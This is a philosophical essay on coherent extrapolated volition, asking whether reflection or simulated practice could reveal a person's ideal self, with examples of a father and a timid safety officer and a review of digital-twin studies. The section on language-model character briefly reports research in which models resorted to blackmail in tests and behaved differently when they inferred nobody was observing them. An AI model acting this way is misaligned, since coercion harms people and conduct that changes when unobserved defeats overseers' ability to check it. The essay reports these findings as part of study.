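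Yudkowsky calls the essay "already obsolete" in its own text, because within two days he had noticed that he was confusing a procedure for finding out what people want with a description of a nice place to live. That correction doesn't affect Fred's case, but a later change does. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page last updated in 2023, he extrapolates people in three directions, so that they know more facts, consider more arguments, and understand themselves better and to some degree control themselves better. The definition no longer includes the people we wished we were or growing up together. He also warns against trying CEV with a first advanced AI, because it would be too hard to get right. The older wording still appears elsewhere, for instance on another page of the discussion site LessWrong, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which an editor last changed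 in April 2026.

The later version is close to simulated reflection, which changes only what a modelled person knows, considers and infers. If people become better mainly through practice, such reflection might not be enough to reach anyone's ideal self.

### Ideal wants as a theory of value

CEV is a proposal about what an AI should do, and it is related to idealizing subjectivism, an ethical view about what makes things valuable. On this view, something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would want it after an ideal process, such as learning all the relevant facts and reasoning about them without mistakes. Yudkowsky accepts a version of this view, since he thinks that when people ask what is right, they are asking what an idealized version of themselves would want.

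Simple cases make the view attractive. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) describes a thirsty person who stops wanting to drink from a glass after learning that it contains poison, and someone who wants to see a man hanged until they learn that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. In both cases the person keeps the same aims and learns a fact about how to achieve them. Fred's hatred is a harder case because he has two conflicting aims, and something has to settle which one counts.

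David Enoch raised a difficulty for the view that things are valuable for a person because the person wants them. On that view, it is unclear why anyone should improve those wants before relying on them. By contrast, changing a watch's battery so that it shows the right time makes sense, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. The difficulty doesn't arise for people who think that wants should be guided by what is valuable. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) discusses James Griffin's view that it is reasonable to desire only what is good. Aristotle can say something similar, since he thinks that a good person sees correctly what is already noble, so practice improves a person's judgement much as a new battery improves a watch.

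An idealizing subjectivist might answer that people want to have their wants corrected, as Fred does. This is fair, but it makes a person's wish to be better the reason for idealizing them. Idealization then has to lead to the self they wish to become, which may not be a better-informed version of their present self.

### A father who wishes he were patient

A father listens to his six-year-old daughter read aloud for half an hour every evening. When she stops at a long word, he says it for her, and his voice gets sharper as she reads on. He dislikes this about himself and wishes he were patient. His firm then offers him a promotion that would keep him at work until after her bedtime. He wants to accept, and he could pay a tutor to listen to her instead.

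Suppose an adviser tries to work out what he would want if he were the patient father he wishes he were. He starts by correcting his beliefs. He thinks his daughter stops because she isn't trying, but she is sounding out the letters, and she learns less when he says the word for her. He also assumes the tutor would teach her faster, but she would do equally well with a father who waited. Once he knows this, he is less annoyed with her, and he can no longer tell himself that he would take the promotion for her sake. But he still finds the evenings tedious and wants the job.

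Next, the adviser gives the modelled father as much time to think as he likes. In Yudkowsky's example, someone thinks they want to outlaw green shoes out of goodness, but would change their mind if they saw a printout of their own emotions, which shows a lot of bitterness. The father similarly sees that he snaps because he is worrying about unfinished work, and that he would think badly of another father who did the same. He decides that he ought to wait when she stops.

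He may also decide, out of duty, to turn down the promotion. But he could just as reasonably conclude that a tutor who likes teaching would be better company for her than a father who is forcing himself to be patient. That might be good advice for him as he is now, but the adviser was supposed to find out what he would want if he were patient.

A patient father would have a reason to stay at home that this man lacks. He can hear whether his daughter has stopped to think or has given up, so he knows when to help. He is curious which sounds she will try and enjoys the moment she gets the word. The modelled father knows that some parents feel this way, but the evenings still bore him. In Aristotle's terms, reflection has made him continent at best.

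Distance, as Yudkowsky defines it, doesn't measure this gap very well. If someone told the father that patient parents enjoy these evenings, he would readily agree, so the idea is a short distance from him. But he could still be years away from enjoying them himself.

### An argument from practice

Aristotle never considered extrapolation, but his views on practice can be turned into an argument that the adviser was bound to fall short:

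1. A person's ideal self has tastes and perceptions that the person lacks now.
2. People acquire some of these only by acting.
3. Simulated reflection changes only what a modelled person knows, considers and infers.
4. So simulated reflection does not reach the person's ideal self.

Whether premise 1 is true depends on what the person wishes for. The father might want only to stop snapping. He can specify that in advance, and a modelled father who silently counted to ten at every long word would fulfil that wish without enjoying anything. Many wishes to be better are probably like this. For example, a man who wishes he didn't gamble may just want to keep his wages.

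But this father wants to be patient, as his mother was, and he doesn't know everything her patience involved. Callard's aspirants also aim at something they only partly grasp. Yudkowsky points out that nobody can find out what the made-up word "flongy" should mean by asking what they would mean by it if they were flongier. Extrapolation therefore has to start from the person's present judgement and move in steps, first to what they would count as wisdom if they knew more, and then to what that wiser self would count as wisdom. So the adviser has to start from the father's present idea of patience, though that idea may change along the way, as Fred's idea of a celestial being would.

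Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubted that a fully informed self could guide people on such questions. Beaulieu (1997) explains the objection that these theories identify a person with their current motives, so they can't properly address what kind of person to be, because someone's ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among their motives. This seems right, and Yudkowsky's 2004 essay treats Fred this way. But from this the adviser learns only that the father wants to be patient, and still has to find out what a patient man would notice and enjoy. So premise 1 seems true of people whose ideal is a virtue, though not of everyone who wants to improve.

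### Whether knowledge would be enough

Socrates would reject premise 2. Aristotle reports that Socrates thought the virtues were all forms of knowledge and that nobody acts against what they know to be best. If so, a father who fully understood why he should wait would already be patient, and any remaining irritation would mean he had not understood something.

Aristotle partly agrees. In Book VII he compares incontinent people to drunks reciting the verses of Empedocles, and to beginners who can string together the sentences of a subject they don't yet know. He says the knowledge has to become part of them, and that this takes time. Socrates could accept this and say that the father won't really know he should wait until he is patient. But then facts and arguments alone can't give him that knowledge, so this reply doesn't help anyone who wants to reach the ideal self by reflection.

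Imagination might supply some of what the father lacks, though the philosopher L. A. Paul is sceptical about how much (*Reply to Symposiasts*, 2019). She says that a blind man who hears that green would be his favourite colour still doesn't know what green is like, and that someone who has watched a film about Vietnam can't tell a veteran that they know what it was like to fight there.

Paul's best-known example is a person deciding whether to have a child. Cath (2022), in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, reconstructs her argument roughly as follows:

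1. People can know what an experience is like only if they have had it.
2. They can estimate the value of what it is like only if they know what it is like.
3. So they can estimate this value only if they have had the experience.

If this argument is sound, a father who has never been patient with his daughter can't estimate how good patient evenings with her would be, however long he reflects.

Cath objects that people can know what something is like to different degrees. Gold knowledge comes from having had the experience, bronze only from sources such as books and testimony, and silver from combining such sources with similar experiences of one's own. For example, an ambulance officer who reads a soldier's account of war can compare parts of it with treating injured people in shock. The first premise is true only of gold knowledge, so the argument works only if the second premise also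 requires gold knowledge. It is far from obvious that silver knowledge could never support a rough estimate.

Cath also argues from how people imagine things they *have* experienced. Someone deciding whether to return to the Isle of Skye has to imagine another holiday there, and an imagined holiday leaves out much of a real one. Paul accepts that this imperfect model can be good enough. Cath concludes that an imperfect model built from similar experiences could in principle be good enough too.

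Cath grants that the gap may be too wide for someone who lacks a whole sense, but the father is more like the ambulance officer than the blind man. Perhaps he restores old clocks at weekends and can happily spend an hour on one stuck wheel. If he imagines being that absorbed in his daughter's reading, he may get a fair idea of why someone would want to be there.

This weakens premise 2 less than it may seem to, because knowing what it is like to enjoy something is different from enjoying it. A former smoker knows what it was like to love cigarettes but may now find them disgusting. The father could estimate the value of patient evenings accurately and still be bored during them.

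The perceptions he lacks are easier to supply. He might learn to tell his daughter's two kinds of pause apart by listening to recordings, and an adviser with enough recordings could add this to what the modelled father knows. If Hampson is right, the father would still miss whatever people notice only when they do the waiting themselves. Even so, premise 2 is clearly more plausible about tastes than about perceptions.

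The word "only" is also too strong if it rules out every other route, since a pill could in principle make someone a just person overnight. A safer version of premise 2 is that people ordinarily acquire some tastes by acting, and that facts and arguments don't supply them. This version is enough for the argument, because simulated reflection can use only facts and arguments.

### Whether reflection changes more than beliefs

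Premise 3 is true by definition, but real reflection may not fit the definition. People who reflect seriously have to return to questions they are tired of, listen to opponents and give up arguments they were proud of. After a year of this, they might be fairer and calmer as well as better informed. Reflection would then be a practice, and an adviser who modelled it faithfully would be modelling some practice too.

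Reflection might be practice in the wrong thing, though. A year of thinking could make the father patient with arguments, but it gives him no practice with a child who cries when he sighs. If traits are as narrow as Doris believes, this patience may not extend to bedtime reading. The surveys of ethics professors support this doubt, since people who reflect for a living did not reliably behave better than their colleagues.

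An extrapolation can also change a person without any reasoning. Yudkowsky reduces Fred's hatred of Steve and looks at what Fred then wants, which is more like giving Fred a pill than arguing with him. The later version is similar, because the people in it have better self-control or can modify themselves. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

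Fred suits this method because, as far as Steve is concerned, Fred's ideal self is Fred with something taken away. The adviser could also take away the father's irritation, but the result might be a man who sits calmly beside his daughter and reads his email. To make him patient, the adviser would have to add an interest in how she reads, and would need to know what sort of interest to add, how strong to make it, and which of his other interests it would displace. The father can't tell the adviser this because he hasn't developed the interest yet.

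### Sobel and Rosati on advisers who know everything

Perhaps an adviser with unlimited information could fill in the details. Peter Railton defined a person's good as what they would want themselves to want if they were fully and vividly informed and made no mistakes in reasoning. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, calls this informed self an "Ideal Advisor" and says the question is what this advisor would want the person to pursue.

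The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that such an adviser is impossible. To compare the father's possible lives, the adviser has to know what each of them is like, and may be unable to learn some of this without living them. But if the adviser lives them all in turn, the earlier lives will affect how the later ones feel. Someone who remembers a hundred lives can't find out what it is like for a man with one child to hear her read her first whole page. The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but would then have verdicts from different points of view and no obvious way to choose between them.

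Rosati describes a similar difficulty in ordinary choices, such as between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business. Whichever life people choose, they become different persons, with different loves and hates, and come to value some of what that life contains. If the father takes the promotion, he may come to love the work and find children's books even duller. If he stays at home, he may come to think his ambition was childish. According to Norlin, Rosati also holds that a person's good must connect with what they care about. An adviser who had lived a hundred lives might recommend something the father would not care about.

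The best reply to Sobel is that he asks for too much. People compare careers without knowing perfectly what each would be like, and an adviser who was usually about right would be worth listening to. The father also needs a comparison of only two lives, both fairly ordinary. Another reply is that if well-informed versions of the father disagree, there may be no fact about which life is better for him. CEV can allow for this, since Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open where it can't predict what people would choose.

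Rosati's difficulty is harder to avoid, because each of the two later fathers might approve of his own life. Paul shows that such approval can prove little. Even if everyone who had a lobotomy were content afterwards, that would be no reason to have one, because the operation would have produced the contentment. Paul concludes that people facing such choices should ask which new self they want to discover. The father has already answered part of that question, since he wished to be patient before anyone offered him a promotion. That wish gives him a reason to listen to his patient self, but not to a self who has come to love working late.

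### Warnings and instructions

An adviser may be able to predict what the modelled father would want if he were patient without first making him patient. Yudkowsky treats this as a question of fact whose answer an AI can approximate, so an adviser could study fathers who are already patient. Even if the argument from practice shows that the modelled father can't reach his ideal self by reflecting, an observer who learns from other people's practice might still be able to describe that self.

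The description would be more reliable on some points than on others. Some patient fathers take a promotion and read with their children at weekends, and others turn the promotion down. The adviser can't easily tell which kind this man would be, because that depends on what he would come to enjoy. But hardly any patient father would be glad to have snapped at a six-year-old over a long word. So the adviser could be much more confident in warning him against snapping than in telling him to refuse the job.

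Yudkowsky proposed a similar asymmetry for CEV, in which distance and spread weaken an instruction to do something much faster than a warning against doing something. If people's remote future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a better reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Later in the essay he says that these rules may not belong in the AI's starting design. But they suit an adviser who relies on reflection, because the details such an adviser lacks matter more for instructions than for warnings.

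Following good advice would not by itself make the father patient. If he heeds the adviser's warning tonight, he will keep quiet when his daughter stops at a long word, but he will probably still be looking at the clock. Yudkowsky hoped CEV would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", not do people's growing up for them. He thought people should work out their own philosophies instead of asking their extrapolated selves for one.

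## Whether simulated practice can stand in for a lived life

An AI that models only how a person would reflect may not identify their ideal self, because people develop some of their tastes by acting. The strongest reply to this objection is that the AI could also model the person acting.

A woman who keeps the safety records for a building firm knows that some of the scaffolding is loose, but she has said nothing because her boss shouts at anyone who holds up the work. She wishes she were brave. (Aristotle reserved courage in the strict sense for facing death, above all in war, but most people would call it brave to stand up to this boss.) Suppose a powerful AI has to work out what she would want if she were brave. It could build a model of her and put the model through several years of practice. The modelled woman mentions a broken ladder, gets shouted at and finds that she can stand it.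 She visits a bricklayer who fell from a platform she had passed as safe. By the end she may care more about the bricklayers than about her boss's temper.

This reply accepts that people become better by practising. It also fits the cases of the duplicate and the pill, which suggested that practice is the usual cause of virtue and not part of it. If that is right, it doesn't matter that the woman herself never practised, as long as the AI gets the effects of practice right.

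### Running the practice and predicting its result

The AI could simulate the woman's practice in full, working out what she notices, feels and decides at every moment and how each day changes her for the next. Or it could predict the outcome without simulating every step, just as someone can sum the numbers from 1 to 100 by multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result instead of adding them one at a time. A doctor can likewise predict roughly when a broken wrist will heal without modelling individual bone cells. Either method would suit CEV, since Yudkowsky asks only that the AI approximate the answer.

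Researchers can already predict some events in people's lives from records of earlier ones. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, a program that learns to predict text, on the life histories of about 65,000 people from a long-running German survey. They wrote each life as a list of events such as finishing school, changing jobs or having a child. When they cut a history off at a random point, the model correctly predicted what kind of event came next 61.6 per cent of the time. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3 per cent of the time, compared with 15.0 per cent for the next-best method.

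The simulation worked without anyone in it having to finish school or get married. But such outward events reveal little about character. A brave woman and a timid one could both leave a building firm at forty, the first because she reported unsafe scaffolding and the second because she couldn't face reporting it.

Some people who discuss coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) doubt that there are shortcuts to what a person really wants. On their view, this isn't settled until the person has worked it out through a process they would have to choose for themselves, which might be much like living a life. Even a superintelligent AI could then predict the outcome only by simulating the process in detail. An outcome predicted any other way wouldn't have the authority of the person's own judgement.

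This combines a claim about prediction with a claim about authority. Whether a shortcut exists depends on how people change, and nobody understands that well enough to rule one out. If the worry is about authority, running the full simulation doesn't obviously help, because the woman doesn't live through that either.

### What a simulation would have to get right

A critic of CEV has proposed four thought experiments, and each yields a requirement for any extrapolation.

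A robot vacuum cleaner might have a map of a house, a planner and the goal of clean floors. If an AI extrapolated it by giving it a map of the whole Earth and a better planner, the robot would set out to vacuum every floor on Earth. It would never learn that other things matter more than clean floors. So whatever the AI extrapolates must be able to revise its goals as it understands more, as well as pursue them better. People seem able to do this. The woman might at first want to keep her job and later want the bricklayers to be safe. But nobody can say exactly what makes her different from the robot, so it is hard to check whether a model of her has it too.

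It sounds absurd for an AI to work out what a much wiser person would dream about and act on that. But dreams and wants both occur in people's minds, so a defense of CEV needs a reason for the AI to act on wants and not dreams. Aristotle can supply part of the reason, because decisions come from deliberation and dreams don't. The AI should therefore work out what the woman would decide if she were brave. It would still have to ignore many of those decisions, since being brave wouldn't give her choice of wallpaper any more authority.

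The Twitter imitator is a table that records how often each word follows each other word in one person's posts. A computer can use it to produce phrases a bit like that person's, but no amount of extrapolation would make the table wise, because it leaves out whatever in the person could become wise. A language model trained on the same posts would capture more of the person, and one trained on recordings of their whole life would probably capture more still. For simulated practice to stand in for a lived life, the model must keep the part of the person that can mature, and nobody knows how much detail that takes.

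Finally, if researchers who were convinced that the planets govern people's lives built a simulated world and adjusted it to fit their beliefs, the planets would govern lives there too. Someone who lived in it for a thousand years would come out believing in astrology. A simulated world therefore has to let people learn things that its designers don't believe. If the designers of the woman's practice think that bullies always back down, her modelled boss will always back down. She will learn to speak up, but also that speaking up carries no risk, which could make her rash with a real boss.

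The critic argues that designers couldn't catch such faults just by looking at the result, because a much wiser person's advice might look strange to them too. They would need a theory of what in people can become wise. But they could also test their method on people who have already changed, for example by giving it ten-year-old records of a hundred timid building workers and seeing whether it predicts which of them became brave. This might catch a mistake about bullies, though it wouldn't help with ideals that nobody has reached yet.

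### Which trials, and in what order

Designers also have to choose what the modelled woman practises. A toy model with arbitrary numbers illustrates how much the order of her trials could matter.

Let *d* be the strength of her disposition to act bravely, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let it start at 0.40. Each trial has a difficulty on the same scale. If *d* is at least as high as the difficulty, she acts well, and *d* rises by 0.1(1 − *d*). Otherwise she gives in, and *d* falls by 0.1*d*. She faces four trials:

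- asking a colleague to put on his helmet (0.35)
- telling the foreman about a broken ladder (0.45)
- contradicting her boss in a meeting (0.50)
- refusing to sign a false safety record (0.55)

| Step | Easiest first | *d* afterwards | Hardest first | *d* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helmet: acts well | 0.46 | Record: gives in | 0.36 |
| 2 | Ladder: acts well | 0.51 | Meeting: gives in | 0.32 |
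| 3 | Meeting: acts well | 0.56 | Ladder: gives in | 0.29 |
| 4 | Record: acts well | 0.61 | Helmet: gives in | 0.26 |

If she starts with the hardest trial, she ends up unable to ask a colleague to put on his helmet, which she could have done at the beginning. Only two of the 24 possible orders leave her braver than she was. One goes from easiest to hardest, and the other is the same but with the last two trials swapped, and ends at 0.42. Half of the orders end at 0.26.

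Now suppose a supervisor makes sure that she acts well every time, as the father did in the bread shop. Then *d* always rises, and after *n* acts it is

*d* = 1 − 0.6 × 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>

After four acts the formula gives 0.61 whatever the order, and after twenty it gives 0.93. An AI could use it to predict the result without working through the trials one by one. There is sometimes a shortcut without a supervisor too, because once *d* is lower than every remaining difficulty, she will fail all the remaining trials.

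In the toy model, someone has to choose the order of the trials, but this doesn't show that the outcome of practice is unpredictable. The model also leaves out, among other things, that real people sometimes learn from failing, as Curzer thinks incontinent people do through regret, and that they may learn less from acting well under supervision than from acting well alone.

Choosing trials is harder for designers who aren't brave themselves. They might think a brave employee shouts back, and so give the woman exercises in shouting. Like human learners, they could ask brave people how they learned and what a beginner should try first. But they would first have to recognise brave people, and might pick reckless ones instead.

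The critic of CEV thinks this problem is general, and that every plan to use people's future wisdom requires wisdom now. But such a plan may require less wisdom than it would later use. Designers who couldn't define courage might still recognize whether training had made people braver, and could improve the training accordingly.

### How well language models predict individuals

The toy model is also sensitive to where the woman starts. If *d* starts at 0.38 instead of 0.40, she passes only one trial in the easiest-first order and ends at 0.32 instead of 0.61. If real practice works similarly, an AI would have to know about her in particular, not just what is typical of people like her.

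Current evidence on whether simulated practice can stand in for a lived life comes mostly from studies of "digital twins". Researchers give a language model information about a real person, ask it to answer questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own.

Digital twins, which are language-model simulations of particular people, often capture the type of person better than the individual. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, used two language models to build 14,000 twins of participants in a European survey. The twins' answers to 15 attitude questions correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for someone with that profile, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answer. Asking the models again didn't help, because their answers varied much less between attempts than answers vary among people with the same profile.

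More information about a person doesn't always make a simulation of them more accurate. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each digital twin a person's answers to over 500 earlier questions, then tested it on new ones, covering 164 outcomes in 19 studies. The twins' answers correlated about 0.20 with the real people's. Their average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only basic facts such as age, education and religion, and 0.629 for random answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly finds that a low average error can come from guessing how people usually score, though it reports exceptions for some models and traits.

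Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a recent language model. Twins given only demographic facts matched people's answers to a social survey 60.4 per cent of the time, about as often as always guessing the most common answer would. Twins given the interviews and people's other survey answers matched 72.8 per cent of the time. This is fairly close to the limit, since people repeated their own answers only 79.5 per cent of the time two weeks later.

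But the extra information didn't help the twins predict what people would do in five economic games with real money at stake. The twins did about as well as someone who guessed the average choice for everybody. This matters for courage because the woman's bravery depends on what she does when she has something to lose, and she may not be able to tell an interviewer what she would do.

Language models can also make people seem nicer than they are. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models on three months of records from 200 users of a Chinese video platform. The simulated users were too active, too polite and too much like one another, which Chen and colleagues describe as a drift towards a "positive average person". Longer histories didn't reliably make the simulations more accurate. Training models to be helpful assistants may be partly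 responsible for the drift, since *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites evidence that such training makes them behave less like people.

This flaw is especially bad for simulated practice because it could be mistaken for success. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) gives the example of a simulated student with severe ADHD symptoms who may become more focused and organised as a conversation goes on. This happens because the model's training favours such answers, not because the student has learned anything. In the same way, the modelled woman might start standing up to her boss only because language models tend to write about people who do the right thing.

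*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a simulated learner is valid only if its makers specify the learner's state and how it changes. The toy model stipulates both, but nobody can yet specify them for a person learning courage.

These studies mostly test what people think or do now, and none of them tests what someone's character would be like after years of practice. CEV would also use a far more capable AI, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that better information can make a large difference, at least for opinions. So the studies don't rule out an AI that could model the woman well enough, but designers shouldn't assume that a model has captured her because it sounds like her.

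### Whether a language model could be the one who practises

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that current language models can behave well without having a settled state in Aristotle's sense. Zare accepts that they have something like emotions in a limited sense. Researchers have found patterns inside one model that correspond to emotion concepts, and altering those patterns changed how often the model resorted to blackmail in tests. But Zare thinks character requires three further things. The system must have something at stake, such as a battery it can't run without. What happens to it must change how it evaluates later situations, not just be stored in a log for it to look up. And it must have a lasting model of itself, so that its history and values are its own and don't vanish when someone gives it new instructions.

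Zare also cites evidence that a model's behaviour can be misleading. In one experiment, a model followed its training objective when it inferred that someone was observing it, and behaved differently when it inferred that nobody was. The model resembles the people who, according to Aristotle, obey the law only because of penalties.

One reply is that training a language model is itself a kind of habituation. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) pointed out that machine learning and Aristotelian virtue both involve improving through experience, and proposed that machines learn virtue by imitating good people. Some recent results fit this comparison. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) reports that training a small model on texts from a particular field gave it a stable personality profile. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training models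 to avoid risk also increased their preference for short-term rewards.

These results suggest that training affects more than the behaviour it targets, and Zare agrees that training changes a model's dispositions. But the results don't show that a model chooses any act for its own sake. Berberich and Diepold set aside whether a machine's morality would be real. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) gives models a questionnaire about dilemmas and warns against treating their answers as evidence that they literally have virtues.

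Zare's three conditions are also open to question, and Zare admits to having argued, but not demonstrated, that they are necessary. The continuity condition would be too strict if it required a real past, because the ward manager's duplicate has no real past yet seems to be just. Perhaps a settled state requires only that future events *can* change it in the right way.

Zare proposes an experiment in which researchers would push a system away from its usual responses for some time, stop, and see whether it went back to them without a reminder. They would compare it with a system that behaved the same way only because of its instructions. If both recovered equally well, the experiment would not distinguish them. Even a clear difference wouldn't show that a system was virtuous, because a vice can be just as stable as a virtue.

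Even if Zare is right about language models, they could still predict what a brave woman would do, just as a timid novelist can write a convincing hero. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) explains that these models first learn to play different characters by predicting what each might say. Zare's argument matters more if the AI is supposed to simulate her practice in full, because something in the simulation then has to acquire a settled state. A language model that only writes the woman's lines might not acquire one.

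### Practising courage without danger

Zare says people become courageous through repeated encounters with fear. But if the modelled woman knows that her job, her boss and the bricklayers are all simulated, she has nothing to be afraid of. She can rehearse what to say to her boss, which may help her, as mental practice helps a golfer, but she can't practise saying it while afraid of losing her job.

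The modelled woman has to *believe* that she could lose her job, whether or not there is a job to lose, because what people fear depends on what they believe. A sentry who stays at his post all night because he thinks the enemy is coming acts bravely even if the enemy left at dusk. And if the woman had no idea that her boss sacks people who complain, it wouldn't be brave of her to complain. So Zare's contrast between a description of an empty battery, which a system can ignore, and a battery that really is empty doesn't show that the woman needs to be in real danger.

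People can be afraid even when they know they are safe. A climber may be terrified although she is sure her rope will hold, and a vivid enough simulation might frighten the woman too. But she might mainly learn that her fear is a false alarm and then, like Aristotle's professional soldiers, run from a real danger.

The designers would therefore probably have to deceive her. The deception needn't spoil the practice, because she could still learn from how the bricklayers seem to her. But the designers might be wronging someone.

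### Whether the simulated woman could be wronged

If the modelled woman can feel anything, the designers are deceiving and frightening her for someone else's benefit, but it is unclear whether she can. Zare thinks that even a system with a settled character might not be conscious, and that character alone wouldn't give it rights. Zare adds, however, that the question becomes more urgent when engineers build systems with real stakes and lasting models of themselves. A full simulation of the woman would probably need similar features, because her courage depends on what she thinks she could lose and on what she remembers. So as a simulation becomes more like living a life, it becomes more plausible that it matters morally as a life does.

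If the modelled woman does matter, trial and error would be a terrible way to find the right exercises. Running the toy model's trials in all 24 orders, with a full simulation each time, would create 24 frightened women and leave 22 of them more timid than at the start. The designers would then have to decide what to do with them, and switching them off might amount to killing them.

The real woman could agree to the simulation in advance, as people agree to hard training. But she would be agreeing on behalf of someone else, who would have her memories and do the suffering. The designers couldn't ask the modelled woman for consent without telling her that the danger isn't real. Her approval afterwards would prove as little as the contentment of Paul's lobotomy patients.

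Predicting the result without simulating the life would avoid much of this. Liu and colleagues' model can predict that someone will be widowed without putting anyone through a bereavement. But a prediction that had to cover everything the woman would notice and fear might come close to being a simulation, and nobody knows how detailed a prediction can get before it becomes one. So designers have a moral reason to ask for no more detail than they need. They could probably work out, without simulating her at all, that a brave woman would refuse to sign a false safety record.
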